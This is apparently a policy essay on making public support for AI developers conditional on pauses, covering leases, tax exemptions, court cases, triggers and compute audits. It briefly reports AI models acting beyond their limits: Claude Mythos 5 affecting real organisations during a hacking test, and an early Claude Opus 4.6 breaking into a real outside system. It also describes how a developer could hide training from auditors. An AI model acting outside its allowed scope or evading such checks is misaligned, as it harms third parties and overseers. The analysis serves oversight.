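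The same article contrasts car rental companies with landlords. Rental companies rely on deposits because they would find it hard to refuse a careless customer a car later. Landlords often charge slightly less than the market rent, which gives good tenants a reason to stay and makes the threat of losing the flat credible. Public compute resembles the flat, since a developer uses it continuously and the government can withdraw it. If the government renews access every few months, the developer always has more support to lose, so the government's leverage need not shrink as it does with a grant. But the developer has to believe that the government will renew its access in return for good behaviour.

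The gain from breaking a pause may be rising quickly. Nolan reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. If a pause costs a tenth of two quarters' revenue, G would have been $280 million in the autumn of 2025. The clause in the original example, with its expected loss of $1.12 billion, would have been four times as strong as needed then, but only a third as strong as needed a year later. A forfeit fixed in dollars is therefore a poor choice for a company growing at this rate. Tying it to the developer's revenue or spending on computing would help, although some developers would find an open-ended liability harder to accept.

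### When a smaller stake could work

Public support can be worth more to a developer than it costs the government. If electricity, land or advanced chips are scarce, a company that loses them may have to wait years for replacements, whatever it is willing to pay. One sign of such scarcity is that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Nolan.

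Suppose a government leases a developer a site that earns the developer $4 billion a year after costs, with a power connection that would take two years to replace. The lease might hardly count as a subsidy in the public accounts, but losing it would cost the developer $8 billion. If the developer also had $2 billion of grants to repay, its expected loss from a breach would be 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.9 × $2 billion + $8 billion), or $3.92 billion, which is more than the $3.4 billion it would gain by continuing.

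This is the best case for using public support to enforce a pause, but it requires the developer to have no spare private capacity to move to, which is doubtful for companies with commitments as large as Anthropic's. It also requires officials to be willing to shut down a site that may be serving hospitals, businesses and the government itself, so a 50 percent chance of enforcement seems rather optimistic.

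A modest stake could also work if the company already has its own reasons to pause, such as fear of an accident, a lawsuit or the resignation of its safety staff. If avoiding those risks is worth $2.5 billion to it, the net gain from continuing falls from $3.4 billion to $0.9 billion, and an expected loss of $1.12 billion is enough to make pausing the better choice. The stake makes no difference to a company that would have paused anyway, or to one that would gain much more by continuing.

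OpenAI may have been in a similar position during its two-week pause in August 2026, which it began with no subsidy at risk. The risk of losing a subsidy would probably matter more in a longer pause, once the alarm had faded.

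## Which public support for AI developers could carry a pause condition

Public money is a tiny part of what the leading AI developers spend, so a government that wanted to hold them to a pause would probably have to rely on other support, such as land, tax exemptions and contracts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes Elon Musk's xAI) at up to $828 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day.

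| Support | Main recipients | Scale | Present conditions | Can the funder withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Universities, start-ups | Usually thousands of chips per system | Use for an approved project | Easily, at renewal |
| Federal land | Data-centre and power companies | A campus of over $100 billion at one site | Extra power supply | With difficulty, once they have built |
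| State sales-tax exemptions | Data-centre owners and tenants | $928 million in Virginia in fiscal 2023 | Investment and jobs | For future purchases |
| Energy loans | Power companies | $1 billion for one reactor | Repayment | Before it pays out |
| New CHIPS awards | Chip and materials companies | $874 million proposed in July 2026 | Often equity | Before it pays out |
| Defence contracts | Leading developers | Up to $200 million each | "All lawful uses" | Easily |

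### Public computers

Public compute would be the easiest support to make conditional, because the operator grants time on its machines for a limited period, often a year or less, and can decline to renew it. But the main programmes serve universities and small companies.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers free access to computers, data and AI models. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the early donors, so the leading developers help supply this programme and do not depend on it.

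The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to build AI for research. That December, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed agreements to take part. The companies may gain useful data and scientific partners, but they could train their main models without either.

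Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. xAI had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site in 2025, so losing access to Isambard would have little effect on a developer of that size.

India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. By late 2025 it had more than 38,000 chips, which it rented out for less than a dollar an hour each. Start-ups such as Sarvam AI use them to train models for Indian languages.

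By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres attached to public supercomputers that give start-ups and smaller companies computing time and advice. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025. The fund would cover roughly ten days of the five American companies' spending. Still, a gigafactory would be large enough to attract an ambitious European developer, and the EU could write a pause condition into the access terms before any developer started using it.

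### Federal land and electricity

The US Department of Energy has chosen four of its sites for private AI data centres, from 16 it identified in April 2025. The largest recently announced project is at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The investment company Brookfield is to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the power company NextEra is to build gas plants and batteries beside it. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private, and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction.

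The other sites are less advanced. At Savannah River, South Carolina, the department has chosen the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The department turned down all the proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at least for now. Pounds reported in late August 2026, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department was concentrating on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio.

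Like Williamson's franchiser, a government that can end the lease has leverage because the tenant could lose the use of everything it has built. At Paducah, that would be a $100 billion campus, many times the largest repayment in the CHIPS programme.

Brookfield, NextEra and their lenders would bear the loss, but the AI developer renting the machines would decide whether to train through a pause. The lease would therefore have to require Brookfield to include the pause condition in its contracts with developers and to cut off any developer that broke it. Brookfield could probably accept a duty to cut off a customer, but its lenders would be much less willing to finance a building that the government could take back because of what a customer did.

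A phased lease like the one proposed at Savannah River would be easier to use. After a breach, the government could refuse the next phase and leave the finished buildings alone. The later phases would then serve as a holdback, and officials would not have to close a working data centre.

### Tax exemptions and loans

State tax exemptions are probably the most valuable regular support that data centres receive. At least 36 states exempt them from sales tax on equipment. Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million in a project and create 50 well-paid jobs.

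A company exempt from a 6 percent sales tax saves $1.2 billion when it buys $20 billion of chips and servers. That is slightly more than the $1 billion of future support in the earlier forfeit example. The company also has to buy new chips every few years, so a state that ended the exemption after a breach could tax each replacement.

A state would struggle to use this leverage alone. If Virginia made the exemption depend on a pause condition, a developer could build its next data centre in a state that didn't. Several states with large clusters of data centres would have to act together, but they now compete for the same projects.

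Federal energy loans help developers only indirectly. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. Microsoft would suffer if the reactor stayed shut, but it is not the borrower and has other sources of electricity.

No leading developer has yet received a federal guarantee for its own debts. OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a government "backstop" in November 2025 and quickly withdrew the idea. Sam Altman then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres.

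Tighter credit could change that. Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Wall Street appeared to be reaching its limit on AI debt in October 2026. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The five are still among the most creditworthy borrowers in the world, but a developer with large computing commitments and no profitable parent company is more exposed to tighter credit.

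A government would have its best opportunity to impose a pause condition if such a developer asked for a rescue, although the bank bailout suggests the condition might not last long. A guarantee might bind a developer longer than a grant would, because the developer would have to refinance all the guaranteed debt to free itself from the condition.

### CHIPS awards and government contracts

The CHIPS programme now pays for some AI work, but not at the leading developers. The largest such award is $500 million to SandboxAQ, an Nvidia-backed company, to find substitutes for materials that American chip factories now import, including rare-earth magnets. Stan (2026) reported in *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials* that the Commerce Department will receive royalties if the work succeeds, in addition to its shares in the company. The award is important to SandboxAQ, which was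 worth $5.75 billion in 2025, but a pause condition on it would not affect frontier training at OpenAI or Google.

The Commerce Department plans to give $874 million in computing supply chain awards to companies that make parts of AI computing systems. The largest would go to GlobalFoundries (up to $300 million), for moving data with light, and to the memory company Kepler (up to $245 million). *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) welcomes the move from subsidising chip factories to removing bottlenecks in AI computing. The awards total about nine hours of the five companies' capital spending.

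The factory programme has little money left to award. By mid-July 2026, the department had awarded about 89 percent of the $35.5 billion available, according to GAO. The remaining $3.8 billion is less than the five companies spend in two days.

The leading developers do have government contracts. In July 2025, Anthropic received a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones around that time. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, Anthropic would receive $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The wider government market is worth more, because defence contractors also buy AI models and build them into their products.

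### Which developers depend on public support

University laboratories depend the most on public compute. A laboratory that loses its allocation may have to abandon a project because it can't afford to rent equivalent machines. University laboratories are also the least likely to train a dangerous model, except perhaps by modifying one whose weights are public.

A start-up training on India's subsidised chips might well accept a pause clause, because a private replacement would be expensive. The clause could become useful if the company grew quickly, but by then the company could probably afford its own computers, and a condition that ended with the subsidy would no longer apply.

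The leading developers depend on governments mainly for things that money cannot quickly buy, especially electricity and permission to build. They also depend on ordinary access to chips and customers, which a government can restrict even if it never granted a subsidy. Threatening to restrict that access would be closer to regulation than to a clawback, because the developer would not have agreed to pause in return for a benefit.

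Of the support in the table, future phases of federal land leases and state tax exemptions look most promising for a pause condition. Both are valuable, and developers will want more of them. A condition on public compute would be simpler to manage but would mostly bind the wrong organisations.

### Conditions that governments have tried

The US government has already tried to attach AI safety duties to public land. President Biden's order of 14 January 2025 told the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites for frontier AI data centres. Companies leasing the sites would have had to pay the construction costs, bring new clean power, and help the government evaluate the national-security risks of models developed there.

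The order required companies to cooperate with testing but not to stop training after a bad result. No company lost a lease under it, because President Trump revoked it in July 2025, before any data centre had opened. His replacement order removed the clean-energy rules and simplified environmental reviews, as described in RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*. It also directed the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support for large data centres, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

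The Trump administration attaches conditions to federal land when it cares about the result. The Department of Energy presents Paducah as consistent with the President's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills. The project is supposed to generate and store more power than the campus needs, so the surplus can go to the grid. The announcement includes no duty concerning the safety of the AI models. The government could add a similar clause about training to a lease just as easily if it wanted to.

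Researchers have proposed using access to computing power in related ways. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, considers how governments could allocate computing power to beneficial projects and how cloud companies could deny it to developers that break the rules. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests that countries which regulate frontier AI should share its benefits with one another and keep advanced chips from countries that don't. Neither paper proposes public support that a developer would forfeit by training during a pause, and the programmes in the table do not appear to include such a condition.

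### What conditions US law allows

A federal agency can add a condition only if a statute allows it, and the scope varies a great deal between programmes. One of the Energy Department's leasing statutes allows terms that the Secretary considers appropriate "to promote national security or the public interest", which could plausibly cover a pause on dangerous training. The CHIPS Act has no provision on AI training, so the Commerce Department would have a weaker legal basis for adding a pause condition to a grant for chip materials.

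Courts do strike down some funding conditions. In June 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the Transportation Department from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in return for transport grants. Congress had not authorised the condition, and it had little to do with transport. A pause obligation would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge if Congress wrote it into the law that created the support.

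The condition also has to be clear. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court reasoned that a federal grant to a state is like a contract. The state can accept the terms only if it knows what they are, so Congress must state them unambiguously.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a federal law that withheld 5 percent of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court reasoned that the condition was clear, served the general welfare and related to safe travel, a purpose of the highway programme. It also found that the condition did not require the states to violate the Constitution, and that the amount at stake was too small to coerce them.

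Both cases concerned states, which have constitutional protections that companies lack, but the Court has applied the contract comparison to private recipients too. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), it refused to make a physiotherapy company pay damages for emotional distress, because the company could not have known when it took federal money that it might owe them. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a forfeit that appeared only in guidance, so the trigger, the duty to stop and the size of the forfeit should be in the statute or the signed agreement.

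A pause clause would have to cover a developer's private computers as well, or the developer could move a forbidden training run there. The main precedent on conditions that reach outside a funded programme is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded organisations fighting HIV and AIDS on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. It held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

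This ruling protects speech, but stopping a training run is mainly conduct. The CHIPS expansion ban already covers factories that a recipient builds in China with its own money. A developer would probably reply that a model's training and outputs are forms of expression. That argument would be stronger against a clause triggered by what a model says about politics than against one triggered by computing power or the ability to break into computer systems. A clause that made the developer publicly endorse pauses, or stop criticising them, would very likely be unconstitutional.

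Disputes over cancelled federal grants now often go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court indicated that district courts probably could not order the government to keep paying such grants. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025), it applied the same reasoning to terminated research grants, but let a challenge to the agency's underlying policy stay in district court. Both were emergency orders, so they did not finally settle the matter.

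The difference matters because the Court of Federal Claims generally awards money and cannot order an agency to restore a grant. If the same rule covered public compute, a developer that wrongly lost access might receive compensation years later but not regain access in time to use it. That would strengthen the government's threat to withdraw access, but it would also give an honest developer another reason not to sign the agreement.

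### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its leverage to press a developer to remove safety limits. In 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to lift two restrictions on military use of its Claude models.

The military had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Defense Department demanded terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet operate weapons reliably without human control and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

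On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even outside their military work.

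The government has a serious argument. Elected officials, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. If a commander relies on an AI model, the supplier's view of what is acceptable should not decide whether the model works in the middle of an operation. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

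Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had used two different statutes. It won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial motive, so the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without them. Judge Rita Lin concluded that it had not. The department had tolerated the restrictions for two years and given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance. It kept negotiating after the announcement, and its memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

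Lin also found that Anthropic had no back door into the military's version of Claude and no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. Courts usually give the government more leeway when it ends a contract than when it regulates the public, but Lin held that a permanent government-wide ban, with a boycott by contractors, went far beyond ending a contract.

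The other court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a narrower measure that excluded Claude from the department's own supply chain. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on 25 September, it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it found that the department had acted over Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for AI regulation.

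The court's majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

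The courts differed partly because they were judging different measures under different laws, and partly because they disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin's account fits the sequence of events better, since the designation came a day after Anthropic's public refusal and the department kept seeking a deal. The D.C. Circuit's view is more persuasive on the narrower exclusion, because a customer can reasonably avoid a product that might not carry out an order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and it was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

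The dispute is some of the best evidence on how a leading developer responds to a large threatened loss. Anthropic refused to change a policy it cared about, even though it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million and told the D.C. Circuit that customer cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars more. It had reasons of both principle and reputation to refuse, and some customers and employees may have admired the stand. A developer that wanted to break a pause for profit would have less of that support.

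A pause clause could also give officials leverage over developers. If a developer's data centre stood on federal land, a government that wanted fewer restrictions could threaten to find a breach or refuse the next phase of the lease. Many officials are likely to want faster development. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described using federal land as a way to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race". In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

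Governments can apply this pressure without a pause clause, as the Pentagon did, so leaving one out would not protect developers. The clause would do the most harm if the officials who wanted the technology also judged breaches and could change the terms. The next questions are who should hold those powers and how to define the duty to stop.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also creates a risk for a developer that obeys a pause. The supply chain statute covers the danger that someone will manipulate a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. A pause in training should not qualify, because existing models would keep working, but a pause in deployment might if it took a model away from the military during an operation. The developer could defend itself by pointing to a federal agreement that required the pause, but it would not have that defence if the requirement came from a state tax exemption or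 a European computing contract.

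## How a pause clause would be written, monitored and ended

A government could take about half of a pause clause from existing subsidy law but would have to invent most of the rest, including the trigger and the conditions for ending the pause. The model clause below would be part of a five-year agreement that gives an AI developer grants and public compute, with the compute renewed every three months.

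| Part | Model term | Precedent in public aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident starts a 30-day hold. An outside evaluator starts a pause if it cannot rule out a listed capability | None |
| Forbidden act | Work that makes models more capable, on any computer | CHIPS bans reach a recipient's own money and related companies |
| Baseline | Lists of the developer's models and computers | CHIPS agreements record factory capacity |
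| Detection | Logs of all computing jobs, outside audits, certification by the chief executive | CHIPS for certification, none for the logs |
| Judgment | Work stops within a day of notice; a panel decides within 35 days | EU rules let a second body order recovery; none for the stop |
| Forfeit | Withheld support, repayment with interest from disbursement, no buying out | EU interest rules, CHIPS holdbacks, the original bank rescue terms |
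| Release | Safeguards pass an outside test, then a staged restart | None |

### What starts the pause

| Trigger | Who decides | Speed | What the developer can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Whoever runs the tests, now mostly the developer | Days or weeks | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Serious incident | Nobody at first, since the event starts the clock | Hours, once somebody notices | Whether the incident was serious and who caused it |
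| Evaluator's finding | An outside organisation | Weeks or months | The evaluator's judgment and independence |

The record from 2026 is discouraging for capability thresholds, although they look the most objective. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to show how much further they had improved.

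METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times in 2026, and repeatedly agreed that the risk was low but found fault with the evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

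In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and based only on that report.

METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data, but the main question stayed open. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations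 were unsure how to put it together.

A pause clause has to specify whether a pause begins only when an evaluator has shown that a model crossed the threshold, or as soon as the evaluator cannot rule this out. Anthropic's July models would not have triggered a pause under the first standard, but probably would have under the second. OpenAI used the second standard for Astra in August, and confirmed 25 days later that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model clause also uses the second standard.

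One objection is that evaluators can almost never rule anything out, so the pause might be permanent. The agreement can reduce this risk by listing only a few severe capabilities and stating in advance what evidence would be enough to rule out each one. The developer could then prepare that evidence before finishing a model.

An incident trigger avoids much of this uncertainty, because it depends on something that has already happened. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A developer could still argue that such a case should not count, because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

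Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find out until August (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

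In the model clause, an incident such as an AI breaking into an outside computer system starts a 30-day hold, during which the evaluator decides whether a full pause is needed. Developers that search hardest for incidents will face the most holds, which may discourage them from looking. It helps to keep the hold short and to treat concealing an incident as a breach with the full penalty.

The evaluator has to be independent enough for both sides to accept its findings. Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment team and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in the November assessment.

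Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A funding agreement can fix the problem of revocable authority fairly easily. The funder would appoint and pay the evaluator and receive its unredacted findings, and the developer could not end the evaluator's access. The social ties are harder to address because few people have the necessary skills, but the funder could rotate the work between two or more organisations.

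### What the developer has to stop

A ban on releasing new models would be the easiest to monitor, because releases are public. But the developer could keep building stronger models and using them internally to speed up its research. A ban on large training runs would go further but still allow research to continue. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang", in which unused improvements pile up during a pause and produce a sudden jump when training resumes. Someone could also steal the unused improvements before then. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants frontier companies to slow down as soon as possible.

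During a pause, the model clause forbids the developer to:

- train models, run experiments or generate data in order to make models more capable, including by reinforcement learning on an existing model;
- use the model that set off the pause for AI research;
- release that model, if it is not already public.

The developer may keep selling its older models, which reduces the cost of complying and avoids cutting off hospitals or the military. The developer may also do safety research, although some of that research makes models more capable too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count all such mixed work as capabilities work, which would rule out a lot of useful research.

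*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies publish all the code and results from computers set aside for safety work, with limited exceptions. A developer would then have little reason to do valuable capabilities research on those computers, because its rivals could copy it. The model clause adopts this rule but lets the evaluator keep some results confidential, because publication could also spread dangerous findings.

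The duty covers every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a parent with it, as in the contractual part of the CHIPS Technology Clawback. It also covers outsiders who train models on the developer's behalf, and it applies to all the computers the developer uses, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains its estimates of computing use at five frontier developers, also distinguishes use from ownership, because some developers mainly rent their capacity.

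### What to record at the start

The CHIPS programme records a factory's wafer starts so that it can check whether the company has raised them by more than the permitted 5 percent. A full pause permits no growth, so its baseline would mainly be used to identify anything new. The agreement would list every model the developer has, including unfinished ones, and every computer it uses. The developer would have to keep updating both lists, since either would otherwise be badly out of date within months.

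Each model also needs something like a fingerprint. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a perplexity, which is e to the power L, of 10. A lower loss means a better model, so if a paused developer has a model with a lower loss than any on the list, the developer has evidently been training.

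According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on text from the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, six months of work lowers loss as much as about three and a half years did before.

But loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The agreement should therefore record capability scores too. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, partly because models split text into pieces differently (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This matters less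 here because the evaluator would compare a developer's new models with its own older ones.

A developer that wanted to hide a new model could make it look less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to text containing that letter, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might have to read the training code to find subtler versions. Fingerprints are therefore useful for checking the developer's logs but can't replace the logs.

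### Why a compute limit leaks

A ban on training runs above a fixed number of computing operations would be simpler, but a limit of 10²⁶ would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 Claude models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of those models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer operations than that, as Radar Digital reports. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation when it supported California's frontier AI law, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

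The figure includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a regulatory computing threshold of 10²⁵. A lower limit would help for a while. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, they would cancel out a tenfold reduction in the limit in about two years. A developer could also stay under the limit by dividing the work into many small experiments or improving an old model through a series of short runs.

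Limiting pretraining loss instead would leave another loophole. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. The model clause therefore sets no minimum size for a forbidden run. It covers all capabilities work, measured in total chip-hours.

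### Watching public and private computers

The operator of a public computing centre knows who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The operator can also inspect the code if the agreement allows it, and can cut off a developer in minutes. But it cannot see into developers' private clusters, where a leading developer would do nearly all its training.

Dean and Larsen describe how an auditor might check what a developer uses its computing power for. The developer would log every job with its owner, chips, time and purpose, and convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. In an illustrative disclosure, 64 percent of computing goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to safeguards and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle. The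 remaining 2 percent serves customers but also feeds back into training.

The developer would publish such a breakdown every two weeks. The breakdown would describe perhaps 30 projects that the developer had classed as harmless, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic system would not withstand a company determined to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, but even that may be too much. A developer using the equivalent of 500,000 H100s has 168 million chip-hours every two weeks, so a 6 percent error would let it hide about 10 million. At a typical training speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. In about 14 weeks, the developer could secretly reach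 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used.

This calculation probably understates how hard it would be to hide a run, because the developer would have to scatter the work across its clusters and disguise it every day. Still, it suggests that audits could catch a company that kept most of its research going but might well miss one that ran a single efficient project.

Auditors also need to know that the developer isn't using other computers. The model clause requires cloud companies and data-centre landlords to confirm the developer's contracts directly to the auditor, who can compare them with electricity bills and outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. Chips rented in another company's name would still be hard to find, as would research the developer did by using a rival's model as an ordinary customer.

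Some of this is feasible now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing and describes plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could, with very little preparation, require companies to slow down. They are probably right about a company that cooperates, since it needs this information to run its own clusters. The 6 percent figure for a company that cheats is much less certain, because it is an estimate for a proposed system, made by people who want governments to adopt it.

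Under the model clause, the chief executive must personally certify each disclosure, as CHIPS recipients do with their notifications. Dean and Larsen expect that legal liability would lead executives to investigate their own companies to make sure they were not signing something false. Certification does little about misconduct that executives don't know of, or honest mistakes in classifying research.

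Employees can fill part of that gap under an existing US law, the False Claims Act. It lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money, and they usually keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Damages are three times the government's loss, so if a court treated the whole grant as the loss, an engineer who exposed a false certificate for a $1 billion grant could receive hundreds of millions of dollars.

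A court would ask whether the pause had mattered to the government's decision to pay. The case would be weaker if officials had overlooked earlier breaches, as North Rhine-Westphalia did with Nokia. Whistleblowers are more likely to reveal a large project than an experiment known to three people.

### Deciding within weeks

The CHIPS timetable allows 164 days or more before a final decision, and a developer could finish a prohibited training run in that time. The model clause therefore requires the developer to stop the run before arguing its case.

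| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Funder gives notice | 0 |
| Developer stops the suspected work, and the funder suspends support | 1 |
| Developer hands over its logs, code and contracts | 5 |
| Panel makes its first decision | 14 |
| Developer appeals | 19 |
| Different panel members make the final decision | 35 |

If a forbidden run starts just after one disclosure and the auditor needs a week to check the next, the developer would have to stop about 22 days after starting, roughly a quarter of the way through a 90-day run. A run that never appears in the logs could last much longer.

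If the panel has not decided by day 35, the developer may resume the suspected work, so officials cannot prolong a stop by being slow. Requests for information do not extend this deadline. If the developer withholds a record, the panel may assume it would have been damaging.

The funder does not choose the panel alone. If the funder declines to bring a case, the evaluator or the auditor can, just as the European Commission can order a reluctant government to recover aid. These safeguards matter most when the funder owns shares in the developer or depends on its models.

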